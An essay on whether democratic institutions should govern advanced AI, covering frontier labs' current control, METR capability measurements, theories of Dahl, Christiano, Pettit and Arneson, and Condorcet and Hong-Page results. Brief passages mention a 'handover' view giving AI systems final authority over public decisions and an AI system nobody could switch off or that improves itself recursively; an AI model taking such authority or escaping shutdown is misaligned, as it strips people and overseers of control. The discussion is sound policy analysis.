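# Democracy as a way to govern advanced AI: the case for it, the case against it, and the evidence

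## What is to be governed, and what counts as democratic

In a democracy, the people subject to the rules have an equal share in choosing and removing those who make them, along with the rights, courts and free press this requires. Advanced AI means artificial intelligence at least as capable as the best systems of late 2026, including systems that would outdo people at most work. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable AI models, which may change work, war and government for nearly everyone. Political theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether control of this technology should belong to democratic institutions, specialists, the companies or, eventually, the AI systems themselves.

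### The decisions, and who makes them now

Most of the argument concerns five decisions.

- Whether to build more capable systems, and how fast. In late September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.
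- What safety conditions developers must meet. At the White House that same week, six companies promised to have outside auditors assess their internal controls.
- What values to train models on. Developers settle, for instance, how a model replies to someone who asks whether abortion is wrong. Their choice of training data is part of this, and Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, expect the public interest and investors' returns to conflict over how to source and filter it.
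- Who may use AI for force or surveillance. Some American judges already consult a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when they pass sentence. Armies and police forces face the same kind of choice with far more capable systems.
- How to share the gains. President Trump said in September 2026 that AI executives had agreed to support schools near their data centres or help to lower energy costs. A tax on AI profits, paid out to every citizen, would be a much larger answer to the same question.

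A person can want different bodies to make the five decisions, since an argument that succeeds for one decision may fail for another. For example, whether a test can detect a dangerous ability is largely a technical matter, and someone who would leave it to engineers may still want voters to decide how to share the gains.

As of December 2026, the labs make most of these choices, especially in the United States. The government there is still relying on large developers to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The European Union has a binding AI Act, and Britain has a state institute that tests models before release. But Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, includes the labs' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the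 most capable systems. Lazar and Pascal describe the people making the choices as "a few people at very few companies".

The labs also hold much of the information that anyone else would need to choose. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studies how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises them: capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's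 own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. A legislature that wanted to set the pace of development would have those conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

METR also produces the best-known measure of how capable the systems are. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run alone. A model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

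*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran an earlier version of the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam,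 2026) casts more doubt on these estimates. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Models have also lagged on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also improving at hard-to-score work, so the lag may not last. But governing looks more like that work than like a coding task with an answer key, so the 27-hour time horizon is not a measure of fitness to govern.

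### Three places where democracy could apply

People who call for "democratic control of AI" can mean quite different things, depending on where they want the control to sit.

The obvious place for democratic control of AI is a national government. A parliament can require audits, ban particular uses of AI or tax the profits from it, and voters can replace the parliament's members at an election.

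International bodies could also govern AI, since a model built in one country can affect people in all of them, but countries have few ways to make joint decisions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but this arrangement between two governments gives no one a new vote. The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that international organisations could ever be very democratic. In *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?*, Dahl (2015) pointed to the European Union, which has popular elections and a parliament, but where he thought bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites still settled most crucial decisions. To be more democratic, an international body would need citizens who follow its business about as closely as they follow national politics, and some equivalent of parties competing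 for office.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines the term as any method of making binding collective decisions in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. This covers firms, families and clubs, so an AI lab whose staff elected its board would count as democratic. But the lab would still make decisions for billions of people who do not work there, so workplace democracy would not address the complaint most critics of the labs have.

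Some labs have instead invited the public to say how models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because whoever invites the input still sets the agenda and decides where it counts. They think a board of directors cannot adequately represent the societies that the technology would transform. They favour deep public oversight and a publicly funded AI developer, a "public option" that would work alongside the private labs.

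### What makes a government democratic

Dictatorships have called themselves democracies, so the word needs a test. Dahl's test is a set of institutions that a country must have:

1. Elected officials control government policy.
2. Elections are free, fair and frequent.
3. Citizens may criticise the government without danger of severe punishment.
4. They can get information from sources that neither the government nor any other single group controls.
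5. They can form independent parties and associations.
6. Practically every adult who lives permanently in the country has all of these rights.

In 1953 Dahl and a colleague named this system "polyarchy", from the Greek for "rule by the many". The last item came late even in countries that most people would have called highly democratic. Belgium, France and Switzerland kept women from voting in national elections until after the Second World War.

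The economist Joseph Schumpeter used a thinner definition of democracy, which required neither free speech nor universal suffrage. Democracy Paradox's *Thoughts on Robert Dahl's Polyarchy* (2021) contrasts it with a longer, eight-item list of Dahl's. The fuller version suits AI better, because several of the worries about AI concern the items that Schumpeter left out. Dahl includes the fourth item, for example, because citizens cannot understand an issue, or influence what the government takes up, if one group has a monopoly on the relevant information. A lab that alone knows what its models can do comes uncomfortably close to having such a monopoly.

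Polyarchy does not require elected politicians to make every decision themselves. Citizens delegate to representatives, who delegate to administrators, judges and international organisations. Dahl called the resulting bargaining among elites the "dark side" of representative government, but he also thought that elections and the elites' checks on one another kept them well short of despotism.

AI already offers examples. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, an agency whose staff nobody elects, had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning. It can recall them or withdraw its authorisation, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. Courts do similar work. In *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS, but it required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from treating the score as the deciding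 factor. (Wisconsin elects its justices, as it happens. Most countries appoint theirs.)

Such bodies are compatible with democracy because elected ones can overrule them. Congress can rewrite the powers of the Food and Drug Administration, and a state legislature can ban sentencing software. Overruling a constitutional court is harder and may take an amendment, but it is possible. By the same test, an AI regulator staffed entirely by engineers would be compatible with democracy as long as a legislature could change its mandate or abolish it, but not if nobody could take back its powers.

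Democracies also differ in who decides. In direct voting, citizens settle the question themselves, by referendum or in an assembly like that of ancient Athens. Assemblies become impractical as the number of citizens grows. Dahl calculated that if each of 10,000 citizens spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last more than 200 eight-hour days. Under representation, voters elect people to decide for them, but time still limits participation. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave every adult in the district ten minutes would need more than twenty years. Smaller units allow more participation, while larger ones can deal with larger problems. Dahl thought this trade-off was unavoidable. Because AI's effects cross borders, governing it calls for the largest units, where citizens have to delegate most.

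The remaining method is selection by lot, which Athens used to fill most public offices. Its modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen ordinary people hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. Everyone has an equal chance of a seat, and this kind of equality could satisfy the encyclopedia's broad definition. Dahl's list requires elected officials to control policy, so it would allow an assembly to advise a parliament on AI but not to make the final decision.

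### Legitimacy, and democracy as a default

People who defend democracy on intrinsic grounds value it as a fair way to treat people, whatever it produces. Those who defend it on instrumental grounds value its results, such as better laws or safer rights. Many people accept both arguments, and the difference seldom matters in ordinary politics, but it matters a good deal for governing AI. Suppose that a small committee reliably wrote better AI safety rules than any parliament. Someone who valued democracy only for the quality of its rules would have no reason to prefer the parliament, while someone who valued it intrinsically would still object that the committee had taken a decision that belonged to everybody.

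That objection is about legitimacy, meaning the right to rule. A lab plainly has the power to choose its model's values, and it may have the skill, but neither establishes that it has the right. For Rost, legitimacy requires that people be able to follow the justification for a decision that binds them and judge whether all reasonable persons could accept it. On that view, a correct decision can still be illegitimate if nobody outside the lab can assess the grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes the case for having democracy from the duty to obey it. A person can think democracy is the best form of government and still deny that anyone must obey a particular democratic law. Beckman (2021), in *Democracy*, observes that the word "democracy" sometimes stands for a principle of legitimacy. It is better to use the word only for the institutions, because the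 other usage makes it true by definition that only democracies are legitimate, which is disputed.

Calling democracy the default means that it should be adopted unless someone shows good reason to choose another arrangement. Zsolt Kapelner allows for such a reason. He argues that democracy has value apart from its results and that this gives strong reasons to uphold it, but he accepts that an emergency could outweigh them. What counts as a good reason depends on why people value democracy. Better results are enough if only results matter, but if fairness matters too, the results must be better by enough to make up for the lost fairness.

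"Default" can also mean what happens if nobody acts. In that sense, the default for advanced AI is the present arrangement, in which the labs decide. Lazar and Pascal warn that societies are already making a grave choice passively in this way. The labs' deciding now doesn't mean that they should. If democracy is the default in the burden-of-proof sense, the labs' authority needs a justification as much as any proposed council of experts does.

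### Five positions

Egalitarians hold that people should share control of what rules them, and that this applies to AI as much as to taxes or policing. Others defend democracy on its record, arguing that many people with different knowledge and the power to dismiss their rulers decide better than a few. Supporters of guardianship, which is rule by a minority thought specially qualified to govern, reply that AI is too difficult and dangerous to be left to ordinary voters and the politicians who seek their votes. Supporters of handover, a newer view, want people to deliberately give AI systems final authority over public decisions once those systems can govern better than any human body. Writers in a long liberal tradition care less about who decides than about how much anyone may decide, and look to rights, markets and divided power to restrain majorities, experts and machines.

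## The case from equality: people should share control of what rules them

The egalitarian argument starts from disagreement. People who live under the same laws want different things from them and have different ideas of justice, and better information would settle only some of their disputes. Two people can agree on how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster and how many diseases it would help cure, and still disagree about whether to build it.

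### Equality that everyone can see

In *The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano argues that a society must treat its members as equals in ways that they can see. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that a political society exists to establish justice through law and policy, and that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, and their judgments tend to lean towards their own interests, often without their noticing. If one group imposed its view, the others could not tell whether it was treating them as equals or favouring itself. Christiano thinks people have a fundamental interest in having their judgments about justice respected. Giving everyone an equal say does this, because even those who lose a vote can see that their judgment counted as much as anyone else's.

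The same principle limits what a majority may do, because it also requires freedom of conscience, expression and association, along with privacy and a minimum income. If a legislature knowingly violates the core of these rights, Christiano thinks its decision has no authority at all. Suppose it bars one innocent citizen from voting in the next election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, that weight might well outweigh one person's vote and justify the ban, which Christiano finds absurd. He thinks democracy is valuable in itself, but only under certain conditions, much as keeping a promise normally matters but may not if the promise was to do something seriously immoral.

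An equal say is especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes. Christiano's clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with everyone else's. Many modern countries qualify, because so much depends on their shared laws, courts and schools. A catastrophe caused by AI would also give people nearly equal stakes, since anyone could die. Other effects of AI are less even. For example, a translator may lose her livelihood to a model that makes a shareholder rich. But tax laws also affect people unequally, and Christiano's test concerns people's stakes in the whole system of common rules rather than in each rule.

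On this view, a frontier lab that exposes the public to serious risk without asking substitutes its own judgment for everyone else's on a question where it profits from one answer. Even if its directors are sincere and right, the people at risk cannot see that they have been treated as equals.

### Superiors and masters

Kolodny (2023) instead defends democracy on the ground that nobody should have to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy. Pettit (2026) compares this view with his own in *Domination and Subordination*. For Kolodny, unequal power is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, but state officials' power is none of these. His remedy is to give everyone the same opportunity for informed influence over how officials use their power, so that no citizen can point to someone who had more influence and call herself that person's inferior.

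A customer who dislikes a lab's chatbot can switch to another, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a dangerous model. So the power of the lab's directors looks like the kind Kolodny objects to, though the fit is imperfect. He holds that only individuals can stand above other individuals, so the complaint has to be about the executives rather than the company. He also thinks hierarchy arises only in "genuine relationships", and it is not obvious that a chief executive has one with a farmer who has never used the product.

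Pettit's idea of domination explains the farmer's case better. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. His model is Roman slavery, where a slave with a gentle master might do as he pleased all day, but only with the master's permission. His modern example is an employer who lets staff speak freely at election time but could fire them for their political opinions, so they still depend on the employer's will.

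Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Companies can dominate people, just as individuals can. Pettit thinks the law should restrain, among other powers, the power to act with negligent indifference to other people's interests. An AI lab has that power if it is free to take risks with public safety.

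A lab's good intentions make no difference. The safety promises that AI companies made to the White House resemble a kind master's promises as long as the companies can drop them. Pettit thinks laws are needed because they restrain the powerful whatever their attitude.

He distinguishes having power over someone from possibly acquiring it later. A lab that could release a dangerous model tomorrow dominates people now, but the possibility that a lab might one day own a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field) does not yet amount to domination. People should worry about that possibility in proportion to its likelihood.

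Pettit also allows for complaints where nobody has done wrong. When a new technology makes hard-earned skills redundant, the worker's complaint belongs with the state, which could provide for her but has not. A displaced translator could therefore have a claim to support without showing that any lab behaved badly.

### Whether to build it at all

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), an earlier version of *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal apply the idea of equal standing to the first of the five decisions. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They complain that public debate has been about "guardrails", the rules to limit AGI's harms, as if AGI were inevitable. They want the public to decide first whether anyone should build it, and they cite human cloning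 as proof that societies can stop a technology. The precedent is not very reassuring, since cloning people never offered the profits or military advantages that AI does.

Lazar and Pascal put this decision first because a public that skipped it could not count on controlling the later ones. A system that outperforms people at cognitive tasks will probably outperform them at governing. Institutions will be tempted to let it administer their rules, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set their priorities. This could happen even with a perfectly obedient system, and studies of automation suggest that people are bad at supervising a machine and stepping in at critical moments.

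After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology.

He also thinks that Amodei's proposals would come too late. In September 2026 Amodei suggested that a combination of elected governments might oversee AI or govern it jointly, but said that this would take years. Amodei has also written that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as 2027. He says he worries that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. That is a good reason to divide control among several public bodies, but not to leave it with the companies.

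Like Lazar and Pascal, Lovely does not accept consultation as a substitute for control. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research". Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a similar criticism of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board's procedures can make Meta's use of power less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta having so much of it. Abiri is writing about whether the public will accept a company's authority, not whether the company has a right to it, and the board settles neither question.

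Lovely's slogan proves less than he suggests, since nobody voted for the smartphone either. Elected legislatures could have banned frontier AI and have not, so a defender of the labs might say that the voters' representatives have allowed it. This defence would be stronger if the representatives knew what they were allowing, because Kolodny asks for informed influence, but the labs hold most of the evidence about their models. Lovely's claim that people would vote no is a prediction, since no such vote has been held.

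He also accuses Amodei of a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives". If this means that every person must consent to every risk, the standard is too strict. Drivers and chemical plants endanger strangers who never agreed to the risk, and a rule of unanimous consent would let any one person stop all traffic. The rule would also be hard to apply fairly, because halting AI could harm patients who had not agreed to wait longer for a cure.

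Egalitarians can reasonably demand a share in making the rules about risk. Pedestrians do not consent to each passing car, but they can vote for the people who set the speed limit. American AI labs, by contrast, largely set their own limit on the risk of catastrophe. A limit set by voters or their representatives would still bind people who had voted against it, and it would not settle who should get a vote when the danger crosses borders.

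### Arneson's mountaineers

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to a say. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks only good results can justify giving anyone such power. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he imagines five strangers in danger on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal vote, since the decisions affect all five equally. The climbers refuse and, being stronger, get their way.

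Arneson sides with the climbers. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others. He then changes the story to see whether something else explains this verdict. In one version a mistake means only broken bones or an extra night in the cold. In another the mountain is so tall that the descent lasts a lifetime. He reaches the same verdict in both. He adds that the climbers are not being paternalistic, because they overrule the novices to protect other people.

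AI policy resembles this descent in some ways, since the outcome affects everyone and few people have the relevant expertise. But Arneson's climbers share a goal, and it is clear who has the skill to reach it. If the descent lasted a lifetime, they would also have to decide who carries the heaviest pack and whether to take a faster route that might kill one of them. Knowing how to climb does not settle these questions, and the three experts have their own interests in the answers. This is Christiano's point about disagreement and bias. It applies with some force to a lab weighing the public's safety against its own revenue, but much less to purely technical questions.

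Arneson also argues that equality itself could favour an undemocratic government. He asks readers to picture mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, with Catholics free to vote and speak while a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them. A ruler devoted to equality might put people on more equal terms with one another, though not with the ruler. Christiano can reply that these laws have no authority because they violate the principle that justifies majority rule. But he would then be conceding that equal votes are not enough for equality, and he would not have shown that such a ruler would do worse.

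Arneson objects to Pettit's view with the example of a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop anyone from crossing. The troll is firmly disposed never to do so, and everybody knows this. It dominates the travellers by Pettit's definition, yet they have no reason to fear it. If a government like the troll were the only way to stop citizens from bullying one another, opposing domination would mean supporting that government. The example works because Arneson stipulates that the troll will never change and that everyone can be sure of this. People outside an AI lab can't be that sure of its directors, and even less of their successors.

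Arneson's view offers a lab little support, because he denies that expertise confers a right to rule. Experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, for example if citizens are more willing to cooperate when they can vote. A lab would have to show that its control produced better results than any feasible alternative, including democratic control. In *Debate*, which defends judging governments by their consequences, Arneson agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic.

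David Estlund argues that people who object to being ruled by others still need to address how well voters decide. The mountain example supports his argument, because an equal say is not worth everyone's life, though it may be worth somewhat worse decisions.

### A vote on each decision, or control over who decides

None of the three egalitarian theories requires a referendum on every new model. Pettit wants citizens to choose who governs and to be able to contest what the government does, in the courts, in the media and on the streets. His test is whether someone unhappy with a decision, such as one to build a prison near her home, has good reason to regard it as tough luck rather than as a sign that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to her.

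Suppose a regulator answerable to parliament licenses a model after a public hearing, and our translator then loses her job to the model. She can challenge the licence and vote against the government, and she may reasonably conclude that the system was fair even though it decided against her. If a company instead releases the model simply because it will make money, she has no assurance that anyone considered her interests.

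Kolodny's standard demands less. A system with widespread gerrymandering could still pass his formal test of equal influence. Arneson points out that the test would also allow a random process to settle policy, since everyone would equally have no influence. Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is necessary if officials are accountable and use their power only for impersonal reasons. His theory explains what is troubling about a few executives deciding for everyone, but it supports elections less strongly than Pettit's or Christiano's does.

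Christiano would keep some AI decisions out of the hands of majorities. He thinks individual liberty should settle disagreements about how to live. Choosing a chatbot with particular views on abortion is rather like choosing a newspaper, and a law dictating one answer for every model would threaten freedom of conscience. The same reasoning does not apply to a model that helps judges pass sentence, because it contributes to a decision the defendant cannot refuse. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more public participation is the right remedy for AI's problems.

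The power to choose and dismiss decision-makers is least adequate when a decision cannot be undone. If a minister sets the wrong tax rate, voters can dismiss the minister and a successor can change the rate, but dismissal would be little use after the release of an AI system that nobody could switch off. Equality therefore calls for public approval before such decisions are made. Lovely asks whether any public would let AI systems recursively improve themselves if asked through a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum. A vote in an elected legislature could also meet this demand, provided that its members had seen the labs' evidence first.

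## The case from results: democracies decide well

A perfectly fair vote can still produce a bad decision, which is the worry behind Arneson's mountaineers. Many defenders of democracy reply that large groups of ordinary people tend to decide better than small groups of clever ones. They support this with two mathematical arguments and the historical record on famine, war and economic growth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

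The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the older piece of mathematics in 1785. He imagined a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury convicts or acquits. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters' judgments are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

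P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority.

Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57.5% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, about 99.9%. Condorcet's theorem is that this probability keeps rising as the group grows and approaches certainty. In the same way, the more times a slightly biased coin is tossed, the more likely it is to land mostly on its favored side.

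The result reverses if voters are slightly worse than chance. When each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right only 16% of the time, and one among 1,001 people is almost never right. The argument therefore depends heavily on what voters know.

The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. An expert who is right 80% of the time is less reliable than the 101 voters, and one who is right 90% of the time falls between the 101 and the 1,001. Adding people can make a group less reliable if the newcomers are much less competent than the existing members, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

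Condorcet's argument also requires that the question have a correct answer, by some standard that does not depend on the vote. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is such a question, but how to divide the profits from AI may not be, or at least people disagree about what would make an answer correct. So the argument applies much better to some AI decisions than to others.

### When voters share a source

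Condorcet's least realistic assumption is that voters judge independently. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another in the booth, but they have still read the same news and heard the same experts. If that evidence is misleading, they tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose that half the time all voters follow the same source, which is right 60% of the time. The other half of the time, they judge independently, as before. The majority of 1,001 voters is then right about 80% of the time, the average of 60% and 99.9%. Adding another million voters would barely improve this, because they would follow the same source and make the same mistakes.

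Suppose instead that half the voters follow the source on every question. When the source is wrong, the other half would have to be almost unanimous to outvote its followers, and they never are. The majority is therefore right only when the source is right, which is 60% of the time. In a very large electorate, the source determines the result of every vote once more than one voter in eleven follows it, because the remaining voters split only 55 to 45.

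| How people vote | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% | 99.9% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Half the time, everyone follows a source that is right 60% of the time | 72% | 80% |
| Half the voters always follow that source | 60% | 60% |

In both examples with a shared source, the average voter is right 57.5% of the time, compared with 55% for voters judging alone. Each voter has good reason to consult the source, but the majority becomes less reliable.

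AI models could easily become sources of this kind. If most voters put political questions to the same few models, the electorate will inherit whatever errors those models share. Ten million people who all follow one model contribute roughly one opinion. Asking several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Voters would also be getting advice about regulating AI companies from those companies' own products.

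Even so, consulting AI need not make democracies decide worse. Real voters were never independent in Condorcet's sense, because newspapers, television and party leaders influenced them. A model that was right 95% of the time might well improve on those sources. Fairer voting methods may also reduce the effect of biases in AI voting assistants, according to research summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026).

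Theorists have tried to defend the theorem by asking whether voters are independent given the evidence they share. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then most voters will probably be wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, concluded that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both the competence and independence assumptions.

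Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, under which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". It requires only that evidence helps voters to any given degree at least as often as it misleads them to that degree. As the crowd grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. So a huge electorate can be about as reliable as its evidence, but not more reliable. AI labs hold much of the evidence about AI, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. If Dietrich and Spiekermann are right, publishing more of it could improve decisions about AI more than consulting more people would.

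### Whether diversity beats ability

Condorcet's voters choose between two options they are given. Governments also have to find good options, and in 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a theorem about this, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the idea with a small example. There are four policies, A, B, C and D, in rising order of quality. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but she gets stuck at B. Ben can improve B to C, but he gets stuck at A and C. Ann does better on average. Starting from A, however, two copies of Ann never get past B, while Ann and Ben together go from A to B to C to D, because each can improve the policies where the other gets stuck.

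Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation had 2,000 points arranged in a loop, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points stood for better answers. Each simulated problem-solver had three different numbers between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. For each number in turn, it checked the point that many steps ahead and moved there if it was higher. It stopped when none of its numbers led to a higher point. In a group, each member started where the previous one had stopped.

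Grim and colleagues compared nine randomly chosen solvers with the nine that had the best individual scores. Over 1,000 random landscapes, the random groups reached an average height of 94.82 and the groups of top scorers 92.53. The difference is only about 2%, but the random group did better in 97.6% of runs. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* suggests this happens because the best solvers tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, while a mixed group searches in more directions.

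Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, observe that people have typically taken this result to favour democracy over government by experts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has done the most to develop that argument. She points out that nobody knows which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can pick the right experts in advance. She concludes that a country needs people who think differently from one another, and that the easiest way to get them is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she would replace elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

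Advanced AI seems to fit her premise very well, because few people in 2016 would have known whom to appoint to deal with the AI of 2026. But her conclusion also depends on Hong and Page's mathematics, which critics have strongly disputed.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction only requires that no two options be equally good. Her more serious objection is to the groups the theorem compares. If six problem-solvers are each assigned a face of a die, 50 rolls will almost certainly produce a "random" group that includes all six. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one. The theorem assumes that copies achieve no more together than one does alone, that the best solver sometimes fails, and that all six together always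 succeed, so the random group wins. Thompson pointed out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten real colleagues would divide up the walls.

She also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. When she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

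Her critics have answered some of these criticisms. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) called her objections "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and thought she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, though he valued her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) argued that diversity does explain the simulation's results when measured properly. Grim and colleagues also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They regard the simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main evidence, and it doesn't need the theorem's strict conditions.

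Thompson's point about triviality is harder to answer. A valid theorem can still provide little evidence about parliaments if its assumptions contain nearly all of its conclusion. Romaniega makes this objection to Landemore in particular. Landemore describes one condition as requiring that people be "relatively smart (or not too dumb)", but the theorem requires problem-solvers who never make any option worse. The theorem also implies that they always reach unanimity, whereas Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely does. Romaniega proved a rival theorem, with assumptions he considers at least as plausible, in which ability beats diversity. He doesn't claim that his theorem describes society either.

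The assumption that all the problem-solvers rank the options in the same way fits AI especially poorly, because citizens disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all.

Grim and colleagues offer the most useful criticism for AI policy. They accept the simulation but doubt that its top scorers are experts. On a random landscape, a solver's success on one problem doesn't predict its success on the next, so the best performers are merely the luckiest. Real expertise carries over from one problem to another, as when someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars can probably judge next year's. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights, skill began to carry over, and groups of experts typically beat diverse ones.

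Testing AI models for dangerous abilities probably resembles the smoother landscapes, because what an engineer learns from testing one model helps in testing the next. Predicting how millions of people will use a model may be closer to the random ones. If so, specialists would be better suited to running the tests, and a much wider group to judging the social effects.

Experiments on people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem. *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answer is hard to demonstrate. Whether a powerful AI system will stay under human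 control is such a problem, though a small committee would also find the answer hard to demonstrate.

### Famine and war

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He compared India under British rule, where famine killed perhaps three million people in Bengal in 1943, with independent India, which has had serious food crises but nothing on that scale. He also pointed to China, where famine killed around 30 million people between 1958 and 1961 while the government persisted with disastrous farm policies. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and there was no free press or opposition party to correct them. Sen thinks that elections give rulers a reason to prevent famine, and that newspapers warn them when one is coming.

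Critics have offered counterexamples, such as Bangladesh, which had an elected government during its famine of 1974. Sen could reply that his claim covers only "functioning" democracies, but that qualifier may be too flexible, since one could treat any famine as proof that a democracy was not functioning. The contrast between India and China is still hard to dismiss, though Sen himself pointed out its limits. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher death rate in normal times meant as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's famine had caused. Indian democracy responded to sudden starvation, which makes headlines, but did much less about chronic malnutrition.

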